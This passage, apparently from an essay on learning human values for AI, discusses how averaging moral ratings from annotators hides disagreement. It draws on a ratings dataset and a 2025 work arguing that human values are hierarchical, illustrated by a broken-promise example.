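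Averaging the ratings removes the conflict but changes the concept. Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all the rated actions were adapted from one category of a larger collection. They warn against treating the data as a test of whether a model is moral. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to using a single score, arguing that human values have a hierarchical structure and that a utility function loses much of it. Two people may rate a broken promise equally badly, one because it hurt somebody and the other because they think promises are binding regardless of harm. Their ratings differ only when breaking the promise hurts nobody, so a labeller who wants to distinguish the two views has to include such cases.
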